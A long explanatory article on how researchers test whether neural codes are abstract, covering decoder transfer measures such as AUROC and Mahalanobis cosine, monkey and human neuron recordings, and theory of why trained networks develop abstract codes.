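Many studies of language models report AUROC, the probability that a decoder gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it requires no threshold, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. In the parallelogram example, if the noise is small, the second class scores higher than the first within context 2, so AUROC is 1.

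With Gaussian noise, the difference between a random positive and a random negative score has a mean of α‖u‖ and a standard deviation of √2·σ. AUROC is therefore Φ(α‖u‖/(√2·σ)). The table compares AUROC with the two kinds of accuracy for ‖u‖/2σ = 2 and D = 6σ, the values in the parallelogram example if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| α | Accuracy with the old threshold | Accuracy after centring | AUROC |
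|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

High accuracy with the old threshold is the strongest result, because a fixed readout would then work unchanged in the new condition. Bernardi and colleagues, and Zeng and Wang, report cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) as this kind of accuracy. High accuracy after centring shows that the direction carries over and that a readout would work if it were given the new midpoint. A high AUROC shows only that the decoder ranks the test samples well, not where the threshold should be. Chance accuracy with a high AUROC therefore suggests an offset, while chance performance on both measures suggests a changed direction or a weak signal.

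AUROC's protection against offsets also depends on testing each condition separately. If a researcher pools both contexts of the parallelogram example, the decoder's scores are 0 and 3 for the first class and 2 and 5 for the second. The second class scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75.

The treatment of the midpoint can vary even within one paper. Yang and colleagues' formula centres the data on the test condition, but when they test probes on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, they subtract the training mean from both the training and test data. Any offset between the two sets then remains and can lower the accuracy below what the formula gives.

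### Close classes and tilted decoders

Bernardi and colleagues give two other reasons why a high PS may not lead to a high CCGP. The first is that the test classes may be much closer together than the training classes. Suppose the class means are at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) in context 1 and at (−0.5, 2) and (0.5, 2) in context 2, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The coding vectors are parallel, and a decoder trained on the means of either context has its boundary where the first neuron's rate is 0. The decoder trained in context 1 misclassifies 31% of the trials in context 2, while the decoder trained in context 2 misclassifies only 2% of the trials in context 1. The cosine between the coding vectors can't show this asymmetry because it is the same whichever context is used for training.

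An ordinary decoder trained and tested in context 2 would also get 31% wrong. Comparing transfer with ordinary decoding in the test condition can show whether the signal there is weak or the direction has changed. The PS of the other variable, context, can also be a warning. Here the four means form a trapezoid, and the PS of context is only 0.28.

The second reason is noise that tilts the decoder away from the line between the class means. Suppose the mean responses of two neurons form a rectangle, with the two classes at (0, 0) and (2, 0) in context 1 and at (0, 3) and (2, 3) in context 2. Each neuron's noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in the two neurons has a correlation of 0.8. A decoder that uses only the first neuron, the one whose mean differs between the classes, is 84% accurate in both contexts.

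The best linear decoder for context 1 subtracts 0.8 times the second neuron's rate from the first neuron's, which cancels much of the shared noise and raises accuracy in that context to 95%. In context 2, however, the second neuron's mean rate is 3, so the subtraction lowers every score by 2.4. Both classes end up on the same side of the boundary, and accuracy drops to about 50%. AUROC in context 2 is 0.99, compared with 0.92 for the simpler decoder, so whether the subtraction helps or harms transfer depends on the measure. If the noise in context 2 were correlated at −0.8, the subtraction would add noise there and AUROC would fall to 0.80.

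The PS can still help predict transfer. Bernardi and colleagues expect a high PS to come with a high CCGP when the noise is equally strong in all directions and the coding directions of different variables are nearly orthogonal. In their recordings, the two measures largely agreed.

### Transfer below chance

An error of 84% at α = −0.5 means that the decoder uses the right line in activity space but assigns the labels in reverse. In the notation used for the four arrangements, the two coding vectors of context, 2(a + d) and 2(a − d), have a dot product of 4(‖a‖² − ‖d‖²), so they point in opposing directions whenever the combination component d is longer than the shared component a.

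An offset alone can't push accuracy below chance if α is positive, the classes are equally common and the noise is the same in both, because the longer error formula then never exceeds 50%, however large D is. Under these conditions, accuracy clearly below chance is evidence of an inverted direction. AUROC does not depend on offsets within a condition, so an AUROC below 0.5 is also evidence of inversion.

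Yang and colleagues, for example, analyzed recordings from macaque visual cortex. They chose four categories of objects that combine two variables: whether an object has limbs (which include a table's legs) and whether it is natural. They trained one decoder to tell tables from boats, then tested it on telling animals from fruits. In V4, an intermediate visual area, the average transfer accuracy was 0.371 for limbs and 0.389 for naturalness. In the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage, it was 0.599 and 0.655. On the formula's assumptions, the V4 results mean that the combination component was longer than the component for either variable. Activity in V4 would then separate boats and animals from tables and fruits more strongly than it separated objects by limbs or by naturalness.

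Inversion can also result from how researchers label the classes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained one probe on statements that came after an instruction to be dishonest, and labelled the true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. On ordinary true and false statements, the probe's AUROC was about 0.28. Swapping the two labels in the training set would have made it about 0.72.

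The choice of training conditions can also reverse a direction. In the parallelogram example, a decoder trained on the first class in context 1 and the second class in context 2 learns the vector (5, 1), which mostly reflects context. The vector between the two held-out means is (−1, −1). The cosine between these vectors is −0.83, and the decoder misclassifies both held-out conditions. The other diagonal split fails in the same way. Averaged over all four splits, the CCGP of class is 0.25, even though its PS is 1.

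Averaging across splits can also hide inversions. If accuracy is 0.9 on half of the splits and 0.1 on the other half, CCGP is 0.5, the same as if the decoder had learned nothing that applied to the new conditions. Only the individual split scores distinguish the two cases.

### Weighting directions by the variance of the data

The PS compares vectors between means. Researchers who work on language models often compare the weight vectors of trained probes instead, but the plain cosine between those vectors can be misleading. Ying and colleagues studied activations from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which have 8,192 dimensions, but the data effectively occupied fewer than 100 of them. A probe's weights along the remaining directions hardly affect its scores, so two probes can produce nearly the same scores even when those weights differ greatly.

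The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by weighting each direction by how much the test data vary along it. For probes with weight vectors w_A and w_B, and test data with covariance matrix Σ, it is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores across the test data. For example, suppose the activity has a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another, with no correlation between them. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a plain cosine of −0.8, which suggests that they disagree. Their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.998, because almost all the variation in both scores comes from the first axis. (The more familiar Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of Σ, because it compares data points rather than weights.)

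Ying and colleagues tested how well the Mahalanobis cosine predicts transfer by comparing each probe with a reference probe trained on the test dataset. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained nearly all the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with an R² of 0.56 for the plain cosine. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including one pair with a transfer AUROC of 0.99. Across five kinds of simulated data, some skewed or with many extreme values, R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 for the plain cosine.

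A follow-up paper, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), proves why the relationship is nearly linear. Let s be the distance between the test classes along the transferred probe, divided by the noise along it. For a decoder that points along a difference of means, s is α‖u‖/σ, so AUROC is Φ(s/√2), as before. Let z be the highest value of s that any linear decoder could reach on the test data. The reference probe in the proof is the one that reaches it, known as Fisher's linear discriminant. For balanced classes, Σ is the average covariance within the classes plus a quarter of the outer product of the class difference with itself. Substituting this into the definition gives

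cos_Σ = (s/z) · √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

which approaches s/√(4 + s²) when z is large. Both the cosine and AUROC then rise with s and level off in similar ways:

| s | Mahalanobis cosine (large z) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

AUROC rises by about 0.6 for each unit of cosine until the cosine reaches about 0.7, and then flattens. The close fit is thus largely a mathematical consequence of two quantities depending on the same ratio, rather than evidence of anything special about how language models represent truth. The follow-up also found an R² above 0.93 in three language models, at several layers, and on datasets about gender and general language tasks, while the plain cosine's R² fell as low as 0.06.

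The proof also predicts when the linear fit should worsen. If the reference probe points along the difference of means, R² falls to 0.79. If Σ includes only within-class variation, R² falls to 0.83, because the cosine becomes s/z and no longer levels off along with AUROC. In simulations, mixing tasks with very unequal class sizes lowered R² to 0.84, and mixing tasks with weakly separated classes lowered it to 0.67.

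Weak separation matters most when applying the result to the brain. In the language-model data, z was above 20 for every task. An ordinary decoder for context in one part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex reached about 90% accuracy, which corresponds to a z of only about 2.6 under the same assumptions. At that z, an AUROC of 0.76 would correspond to a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.57 instead of 0.45, so we can't apply the line found in language models to such recordings without adjustment.

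Computing the Mahalanobis cosine also requires labelled data from the test condition, to train the reference probe. Anyone who has those labels can measure transfer directly, so the cosine is more useful for explaining why a probe transfers than for predicting whether it will. It does not detect a misplaced threshold either, because a covariance does not depend on the mean of the data. In the parallelogram example, the decoders from the two contexts have identical weights, so their Mahalanobis cosine is 1, even though each is only 50% accurate in the other's context.

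## What has the test found in monkey and human brains?

Neurons in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of monkeys and people often encode variables in an abstract format. Which variables pass the test depends on the brain area, the moment within a trial and what the subject has learned. The fullest data come from the two monkeys that Bernardi and colleagues recorded. In a later study, patients with electrodes in their brains did almost the same task. Two studies published in 2026 followed monkeys as they learned a new rule and people as they chased targets around a screen.

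### Two monkeys and a hidden context

Each trial began with the monkey holding down a button. One of four familiar fractal pictures then appeared for half a second. For two of the pictures, the monkey had to release the button within 900 milliseconds of the picture's disappearance, and for the other two it had to keep holding. Correct responses to two of the pictures earned a drink, while correct responses to the other two only spared the monkey a time-out and a repeat of the same trial.

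After 50 to 70 trials, the context switched without warning. The correct action then reversed for all four pictures, while the reward changed for only two, which kept context, value and action uncorrelated. No single picture, action or reward identifies the context. All that the trials of context 1 have in common is that they tend to come before and after one another. (A coloured frame gave the context away on a tenth of the trials, and the researchers left those out of every analysis.)

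The monkeys had learned that the rules change together. Their accuracy fell well below chance on the first picture after a switch, as expected if they were still following the old rule. On the other three pictures, which they had not yet seen in the new context, they did better than chance and soon settled at about 90% correct.

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). They analyzed two 900-millisecond windows. The first ended 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, too early for these areas to respond to it, so value and action in that window refer to the previous trial. The second window began when the first ended, and value and action in it refer to the current trial.

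| Abstract? | Hippocampus | DLPFC | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, before the picture | yes | yes | yes |
| Value, before the picture | yes | yes | yes |
| Action, before the picture | no | yes | yes |
| Context, after the picture | yes | no | very weakly |
| Value, after the picture | yes | yes | yes |
| Action, after the picture | yes | yes | yes |

It makes sense for the brain to keep information about the previous trial, because a missing reward is the first sign that the context has changed. The monkeys also lost rewards through ordinary mistakes, and remembering the last action helps to distinguish a mistake from a change of context.

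If the researchers had only checked whether conditions from the same context lie close together, instead of testing generalization directly, they would have found an abstract context code in the hippocampus but missed it in both prefrontal areas.

### Context without generalization in the DLPFC

An ordinary decoder could read context with an accuracy of about 0.9 both from the DLPFC after the picture appeared and from the ACC before it appeared. But cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) was at chance in the DLPFC and about 0.8 in the ACC.

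The DLPFC represented context in an abstract format before the picture appeared, stopped doing so for a sustained period afterwards, and resumed before the next picture was due.

Bernardi and colleagues suspect that the decision causes this. The correct action depends on the combination of picture and context, so the brain has to mix the two non-linearly to choose it. In the notation used for the four arrangements, this mixing lengthens the combination component relative to the context component that stays the same across conditions. The timing fits a role for prefrontal cortex in the decision, since value and action became decodable there sooner than in the hippocampus. But the time between the picture becoming decodable and the action becoming decodable was too short for a CCGP analysis. Testing the explanation will require recording more neurons.

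### Why the code is not a perfect box

If context, value and action all generalize, the simplest geometry is a box with one variable along each edge, which would make the code factorized. Shattering dimensionality (SD) can test for this geometry, because a plane can separate only seven of the 35 balanced dichotomies of a box's corners. Three of the seven separate opposite faces, and the other four separate a corner and its three neighbours from the opposite corner and its three neighbours. A linear decoder makes errors on the remaining 28 dichotomies, however little noise there is.

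Bernardi and colleagues compared the recordings with simulated boxes, separately for each area and window:

1. They placed eight centroids at the corners of a box and rotated it at random in a space with one axis for each recorded neuron.
2. They adjusted the lengths of the edges until the CCGP of context, value and action matched the recorded values on average.
3. They drew 10,000 trials for each condition from a round Gaussian cloud centred on its corner.
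4. They computed SD, and repeated the procedure 100 times.

Before the picture appeared, the recorded SD was 0.70 in the hippocampus, 0.75 in the DLPFC and 0.74 in the ACC. All three values were higher than in any simulated box and more than ten standard deviations above the boxes' mean. After the picture appeared, SD rose to 0.88 or 0.89 in every area, again significantly higher than in the simulated boxes.

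The recorded geometry is therefore closer to a distorted box, the eight-condition counterpart of the distorted square. The distortions can be small. Before the picture appeared, a few principal components described the activity well, yet SD was high.

### Error trials

If an abstract context code helps a monkey choose correctly, it should be weaker when the monkey is about to make a mistake. Bernardi and colleagues tested this using activity from before the picture appeared. They trained context decoders only on correct trials, then tested them on held-out correct trials and on error trials. They excluded the first five trials after each context switch, when the monkey might not yet have noticed it. The table gives the average drop in decoding accuracy from correct to error trials, plus or minus one standard deviation.

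| Area | Drop in CCGP | Drop in ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.107 ± 0.038 | 0.069 ± 0.108 |
| DLPFC | 0.069 ± 0.030 | 0.063 ± 0.090 |
| ACC | 0.065 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.098 |

All three drops in CCGP were significant, which supports the conclusion that context generalizes less well before an error. None of the drops in ordinary decoding was significant, but this doesn't show that the monkeys still had the information about context when they made errors and had lost only its format. In both prefrontal areas, ordinary decoding fell by nearly as much as CCGP on average. Its drop missed significance because the estimates were about three times as uncertain, so they are consistent with no drop at all and also with a drop larger than the one in CCGP.

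### Patients who discovered the hidden rule

The monkeys had mastered the task before the recordings began, so their data can't show how an abstract code develops. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (*Nature*, 2024) reports a human version of the experiment, which Courellis also describes in *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (2025). The participants were 17 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains to monitor seizures. On each trial, they saw one of four images (a person, a macaque, a fruit or a car) and pressed a left or right button. A correct press earned 25 or 5 cents. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct button reversed for all four images without warning.

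A patient who understands the rule can tell from one error that the correct button for every image has switched, and can respond correctly to the next image the first time it appears in the new context. Patients did this more often than chance in 22 sessions. They did not in another 14, although they still learned the correct buttons within each block. Courellis excluded six further sessions in which patients performed at chance throughout.

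In the hippocampus, context was decodable only in the sessions with inference. In those sessions, CCGP and the parallelism score (PS) were above chance for both context and a second variable, the grouping of the images into two pairs, each sharing a button.

This comparison mixes a gain in information with a change in format, because context went from undecodable to decodable. Courellis separated the two by analyzing the images in pairs. For single images, context decoders averaged 0.63 accuracy in sessions without inference and 0.67 in sessions with it, which was not a significant difference. But when Courellis trained a context decoder on one image and tested it on the other, accuracy was above chance only in the sessions with inference. So even in the sessions without inference, hippocampal neurons responded to context, but differently for each image.

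Context also changed the firing of single neurons more consistently with inference than without it. For each neuron that distinguished the images, Courellis scored how consistent this change was. A neuron scored 4 if switching contexts changed its firing in the same direction for all four images, and 0 if its firing rose for two and fell for two. The average score was 1.8 without inference and 2.9 with it.

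Average firing in the hippocampus was also 60% lower in the sessions with inference, or 32% lower without a few unusually active sessions. Lower firing brought the centroids closer together for most dichotomies. The exception was context, whose centroids moved farther apart.

The other areas (the amygdala, three areas of the frontal cortex, and the ventral temporal cortex) showed no such change after the image appeared. The ventral temporal cortex is a visual area where 73% of neurons distinguished the images, and image decoders there transferred between contexts about equally well with and without inference. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex was the only partial exception, with a weaker context code before the image appeared but not after.

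In the monkeys, by contrast, context was abstract in the hippocampus and both prefrontal areas before the picture appeared. Courellis suggests that a context code may form first in the hippocampus and spread to the cortex with long practice. Comparing the two studies can't test this idea, because they also differed in species, images and rewards. For example, the patients' hippocampus did not encode the expected reward, perhaps because the difference between 5 and 25 cents mattered less to them than a drink did to the monkeys.

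The patients' errors, like the monkeys', do not clearly distinguish a loss of abstract format from a loss of information. In the hippocampus, context was harder to decode on error trials, and just before an error it could not be decoded. The PS for context also fell to chance, but Courellis did not compute CCGP separately for errors.

### What instructions changed

Between the first and second sessions, the experimenter told every patient that the correct responses usually change together, and advised them to notice which images belong together. The break lasted about four minutes on average, and the second session used new images. Twelve patients performed well enough in both sessions for Courellis to compare them:

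- Five patients made the inference only after the instructions. Context was not decodable from their hippocampus in the first session. In the second it was decodable and generalized, though CCGP was only just significant (p = 0.047).
- Four patients never made the inference, and context was not decodable in either session.
- Three patients made the inference from the start. The PS of context was above chance in both of their sessions, but CCGP was not, possibly because there were too few neurons.

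Hearing the instructions was evidently not enough to produce an abstract context code, since the four patients in the second group heard them too. It is less certain that the instructions caused the change in the first group, because those patients had also had a full session of practice by then, and no patient practised without receiving instructions. Courellis also did not assign patients to the groups. Some patients may have been more alert in the second session, which could have improved both their inferences and the quality of their neural signals.

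### Learning to reuse a code

In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded from two macaques over several weeks, starting with the first session of a new task. The animals only had to keep their eyes on the screen while a colour and then a shape appeared. The combination predicted whether a reward would follow. For example, a blue square or a green diamond meant a reward, while a blue diamond or a green square did not. In this exclusive-or (XOR) pattern, the colour acts as a context that determines whether each shape predicts a reward.

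As the animals learned, colour and shape became harder to decode from the lateral prefrontal cortex, while their combination remained as easy to decode as before. Decoders of the combination also came to generalize better across conditions. But in this design the combination is identical to the expected reward, so the improvement could have come from the animals anticipating the reward or preparing to receive it.

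A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers added two new colours, pink and khaki, which played the same roles as blue and green. They analyzed activity from before the shape appeared, when the animals could not yet know whether a reward was coming. For each neuron, they measured how strongly context affected firing with the old colours and with the new ones. Across neurons, the correlation between these two effects rose from −0.15 (not significantly different from zero) in the first stage of learning to 0.37 in the last.

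Decoders trained on one pair of colours and tested on the other improved significantly between those stages, while ordinary decoding of context stayed the same. By the end, they were about as accurate as ordinary decoders. This is stronger evidence for a change in format than the monkeys' error trials provide, because no comparable change in ordinary decoding could explain the improvement.

Such good transfer can occur with a correlation of only 0.37. The correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two coding vectors of context, after subtracting each vector's mean across neurons, and 0.37 corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees. Estimation errors lower the correlation, and even a large angle allows good transfer if there is little noise.

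Because Wójcik and colleagues moved the electrodes before every session to reach new neurons, they could track changes in the population but not in individual neurons. Transfer between the colour pairs was already slightly above chance in the first stage, so learning strengthened an existing shared code.

Shattering dimensionality (SD) fell during learning in both experiments. In the patients' hippocampus, however, it was higher with inference than without (0.62 against 0.57), and in Bernardi and colleagues' monkeys it was high alongside abstract codes for several variables. Abstraction therefore does not always come with a loss of decodable dichotomies. Wójcik and colleagues think that training may explain the difference. Their animals faced the whole task from the first day, and one feature, the width of the shape, never mattered, whereas when rules alternate in blocks, information that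 is useless now may soon be needed again.

### Transfer between self and others

Researchers have also tested transfer in people with experiments that involve no hidden context. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, showed 25 patients 100 images from ten categories and recorded 4,917 units in the medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus. Decoders trained to identify the categories also worked on images left out of training. But members of a category can look alike, so this transfer may require less abstraction than transfer between contexts that share no visible feature.

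*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the code for one's own position carries over to the positions of others. The researchers recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 patients, who used a joystick to steer a circle after fleeing squares, the "prey". Many trials had two prey, and the researchers called the one the patient caught "chosen". They trained a decoder to tell whether one object, such as the patient's circle, was on the left or right, then applied it to the other objects.

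| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self | Chosen prey | 0.73 |
| Self | Unchosen prey | 0.32 |
| Chosen prey | Unchosen prey | 0.26 |
| Gaze | Self | 0.79 |
| Gaze | Chosen prey | 0.62 |
| Gaze | Unchosen prey | 0.44 |

The gaze results come from only four patients and 152 neurons, and the last value was not significantly different from chance. The values of 0.32 and 0.26 show inverted transfer, in which the decoder's direction still separates left from right but with the labels reversed. A brain area that read positions this way could not distinguish left from right without information about which prey was chosen.

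Chericoni and colleagues found that the codes for different positions were otherwise largely separate. The ten principal components that captured 71% of the variance in the neurons' maps of self-position captured only 12% of the variance in their maps of the chosen prey's position. This separation is useful because the circle and the prey are on the screen together, and if their positions were coded identically, the brain could not tell which one had moved.

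Two features of the study weaken the case for a shared direction. Chericoni and colleagues tested these accuracies against shuffled labels, a null model that is too easy to reject for CCGP. The positions are also related, because a patient chasing one prey moves towards it, often looks at it, and may be moving away from the other. The researchers fitted each neuron's firing to all the positions at once to separate the positions' effects, but any remaining correlation could produce transfer for the chosen prey and inversion for the unchosen one.

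### Pooled neurons and individual differences

Bernardi, Courellis, Wójcik and their colleagues all combined neurons from different sessions and subjects into one artificial population. Pooling removes the neurons' shared fluctuations and can also hide differences between subjects. A pooled coding vector concatenates the subjects' vectors, so the dot product of two pooled vectors is the sum of the subjects' dot products. Suppose the two coding vectors of context are parallel in one monkey and at right angles in another, and all four have the same length. The pooled cosine is then (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as if both monkeys had a cosine of 0.5.

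Fascianelli and colleagues point out that animals can perform a task equally well with different strategies. One animal might memorize the correct response to every stimulus, while another uses the structure that the stimuli share. Their study found that the geometry of DLPFC activity can reveal differences between monkeys that the level of performance does not. In Bernardi and colleagues' study, separate analyses of the two monkeys gave qualitatively similar results, so it is unlikely that one animal accounts for the main findings.

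The error-trial statistics come from only two monkeys. They were calculated by resampling trials and neurons, which measures how stable a result is in these animals but not how common it would be in others. Courellis's study had more subjects but resampled in the same way, and to test the effect of instructions, it compared groups of only three to five patients. All the human recordings come from people with epilepsy. Leaving out hippocampal neurons from the regions where seizures began did not change Courellis's results, and none of Chericoni and colleagues' patients had seizures that started in the hippocampus.

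### Does behaviour depend on the geometry?

The links to behaviour are correlations, because none of these researchers altered the geometry to see whether behaviour would change. A lapse of attention could disturb the context code and independently cause an error. Bernardi and colleagues also note that a monkey could adjust to a switch without an abstract code for context, by storing a large table of possible trial sequences and looking up what to do next.

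Bernardi and colleagues suggest a more direct test. An animal that already knows the task would see a new cue for each context, paired with only three of that context's four conditions. If the neurons group all four conditions together, the animal should respond correctly the first time the cue appears with the fourth condition. CCGP for other groupings of the conditions would predict where the animal should generalize and where it should fail. They expect such experiments to be very difficult, because each recording session would have to include many situations new to the animal.

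## Why do trained neural networks develop abstract codes?

Researchers can study the origin of abstract codes more directly in artificial networks than in brains, because they choose the inputs, task and activation function and can measure the geometry throughout training. In addition to recording from monkeys, Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to test whether the outputs a network must produce determine which variables it encodes abstractly.

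### Parity and magnitude

The network received images of handwritten digits from 1 to 8. It had two hidden layers of 100 units each and four output units that indicated whether the digit was odd or even and whether it was small (1 to 4) or large (5 to 8). The raw images contained no structure except accidental similarities, such as that between 1s and 7s.

In the trained network, a linear decoder could read all 35 balanced dichotomies of the eight digits from the second hidden layer, which had a shattering dimensionality (SD) of 0.96. But only parity and magnitude had a cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) significantly different from that of random geometries. They also had the two highest parallelism scores (PS).

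The network could also have output parity and magnitude from randomly placed centroids, so the task did not require this result. The explanation must be in how training changes the weights.

A network can also develop an abstract code for a variable that is not one of its outputs. In a second simulation, a network learned a version of the monkeys' task by reinforcement learning. Context was not explicit in its inputs or outputs, but in a considerable fraction of training runs, its last layer encoded context in an abstract format before the picture appeared. Other runs produced different geometries.

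### How the activation function shapes the code

Alleman and colleagues studied a simpler case, in which a network with one hidden layer sorts four clusters of inputs into two classes of two clusters each. The clusters lie at random locations, so no grouping is built into the inputs. They compared two activation functions, which convert a unit's summed input into its output. Tanh is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and 1. ReLU outputs zero for any negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged.

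The hidden layer of tanh networks came to reflect the class labels, with a high PS and CCGP. ReLU networks kept more of the inputs' arrangement. Over training, cluster groupings that the networks were not trained to output became easier to decode from ReLU networks and harder from tanh networks.

The cause is the slope of the activation function. Gradient descent changes the input weights w of a hidden unit by

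Δw = Σ εᵢ f′(w · xᵢ) xᵢ

where xᵢ is an input, εᵢ is the network's error on it multiplied by the unit's output weight, and f′ is the slope of the activation function at the unit's current summed input. In a ReLU unit, the slope is 1 for inputs that activate the unit and 0 for all others. A unit that happens to respond to only one of the two clusters in a class therefore learns only from that cluster and becomes more specialized. In a tanh unit, the slope is close to 0 for any cluster that already drives the unit strongly, so the other cluster in the class has more influence and catches up. The unit ends up responding similarly to both.

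To check this explanation, Alleman and colleagues changed the shape of ReLU. When they made it level off at 1, the networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting it so that its straight part included zero had only a modest effect. Leveling off on both sides is therefore the most important property. Bernardi and colleagues' digit network also used an S-shaped function, which may be one reason its two output variables stood out so clearly.

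The arrangement of the inputs also affects whether a network develops an abstract code. When the two classes formed an exclusive-or (XOR) pattern, neither tanh nor ReLU networks developed an abstract code in their single hidden layer. When Alleman and colleagues moved the input clusters so that a flat boundary could separate the classes, tanh networks switched to an abstract code after a small change, while ReLU networks became more abstract gradually. Adding enough noise to the training inputs made tanh networks preserve the input arrangement again. Convolutional networks that classified photographs showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU, though its size varied.

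### Learning many tasks about the same variables

A network that learns a single classification can discard all information about a stimulus except its class. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied networks that had to classify the same stimuli in many ways.

Each stimulus combined five continuous variables. A first network scrambled these variables into the activity of 500 units. About 4% of the units were active at a time, and their activity had an effective dimensionality of about 190. An ordinary decoder could still read the variables from this activity, but it generalized poorly. A second network received the scrambled activity and learned multiple yes-or-no tasks. In each task, a randomly oriented flat boundary divided the five-dimensional stimulus space in two.

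Johnston and Fusi then examined the 50 units just before the output. They trained a decoder on a new classification, using stimuli from one half of the space, and tested it on the other half. In a stricter test, a linear regression had to predict the exact values of the variables in the untrained half. The table shows how many tasks the network had to learn before it passed each of two thresholds.

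| Training tasks | Classifier above 90% correct | Regression r² above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary through the middle of the space | 8 | 9 |
| Boundary off-centre | 9 | 9 |
| Each task applies to only half the space | 14 | 14 |
| Each example comes with the answer to only one task | 11 | 14 |

The network passed the regression test even though it had been trained only on yes-or-no answers. To do so, it had to recover how large each variable was by combining the boundaries between yes and no.

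Johnston and Fusi explain the result by counting dimensions. For a stimulus x, the correct answers to all P tasks are sign(Ax), where each row of the matrix A is perpendicular to one task's boundary. If the output layer is linear with weights W, training minimizes the squared difference between sign(Ax) and W·r(x), where r(x) is the activity of the last hidden layer. Each training step therefore makes r(x) more like a linear transformation of the correct answers.

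The answers are correlated because they all depend on the same variables. If aᵢ and aⱼ are the rows for two tasks, scaled to length one, the correlation between their answers is

1 − (2/π) arccos(aᵢ · aⱼ) ≈ (2/π) aᵢ · aⱼ

The approximation is close when the boundaries have nearly unrelated orientations. Apart from the factor 2/π, the right-hand side is the correlation between the tasks' entries in Ax, which is a linear and therefore abstract code for the variables. This code has at most D dimensions, where D is the number of variables, however many tasks there are. Training thus strengthens a D-dimensional component that all the tasks share.

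The approximation fails when a task is compared with itself, because it gives a correlation of 2/π (about 0.64) instead of 1. The difference adds a component specific to each task. With ten tasks and five variables, each shared dimension has on average four to five times the variance of a task-specific one, and the ratio grows with the number of tasks. This helps explain why the network needed somewhat more tasks than variables.

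The argument also implies that unrelated tasks should not produce an abstract code. Johnston and Fusi tested this by dividing each variable into two or three ranges, which gives 32 or 243 compartments, and assigning each compartment to a random category. The answers to these "grid" tasks are almost uncorrelated, so P tasks need about P dimensions. Networks that learned only grid tasks did not develop a strongly abstract code, but networks that learned 15 flat-boundary tasks and more than 45 grid tasks still developed one. Their codes combined a shared linear structure with a smaller non-linear component for the grid tasks, much like the distorted square.

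Abstract codes also appeared when networks learned about ten tasks by reinforcement learning, and when the stimuli were pictures of chairs and simple shapes that an object-recognition network had already processed. But regression stayed at chance when the inputs were so tangled that even an ordinary linear decoder performed poorly on them, though classifiers still generalized well.

Johnston and Fusi predict that animals trained on tasks that use three of five variables will develop abstract codes for only those three. The other two variables should still be decodable.

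### A law for the final cosine

Yang and colleagues calculate how abstract a code becomes, as well as whether it becomes abstract at all. Their basic model is a linear network, which has no activation function, with one hidden layer. Its inputs vary in two binary variables, shape and colour. They call the component of activity that changes only with shape the signal mode and the component that changes with the combination of shape and colour the interaction mode. As in the three-neuron example, the cosine between the two coding vectors of shape is α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν is the squared strength of the interaction mode divided by that of the signal mode. This ratio is ν_x in the inputs and ν_y in the target outputs. After long training, the cosine in the hidden layer approaches

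α_final = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

In one of Yang and colleagues' simulations, ν_x is 0.39 and ν_y is 0.08, which gives a cosine of 0.44 in the inputs and 0.85 in the targets. The product of the two ratios is 0.0312, and its square root is 0.177, so the final cosine is 0.823/1.177 = 0.70.

If either ratio is zero, the final cosine is 1. This applies to a network that has a separate output for each variable, as the digit network did, because the targets have no interaction mode. Wang, Johnston and Fusi had already proved that the last layer is perfectly abstract at the global optimum of such a task, for any number of variables. In tasks such as predicting the next word, the targets come from a probability distribution and may contain a substantial interaction mode, so the final cosine can be lower.

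### Why the cosine can rise and then fall

The law follows from how quickly each mode grows. If λ is a mode's squared strength in the hidden layer, and λ_x and λ_y are its squared strengths in the inputs and targets, then

dλ/dt = 2γ λ λ_x λ_y / (1 + γλ)²

where 1/γ is the size of a penalty on large output weights. Growth has two phases:

- While λ is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the mode grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to λ_x λ_y.
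- Once λ is large, growth slows and λ becomes proportional to √(λ_x λ_y t). The ratio of the two modes therefore settles at √(ν_x ν_y), the quantity in the law.

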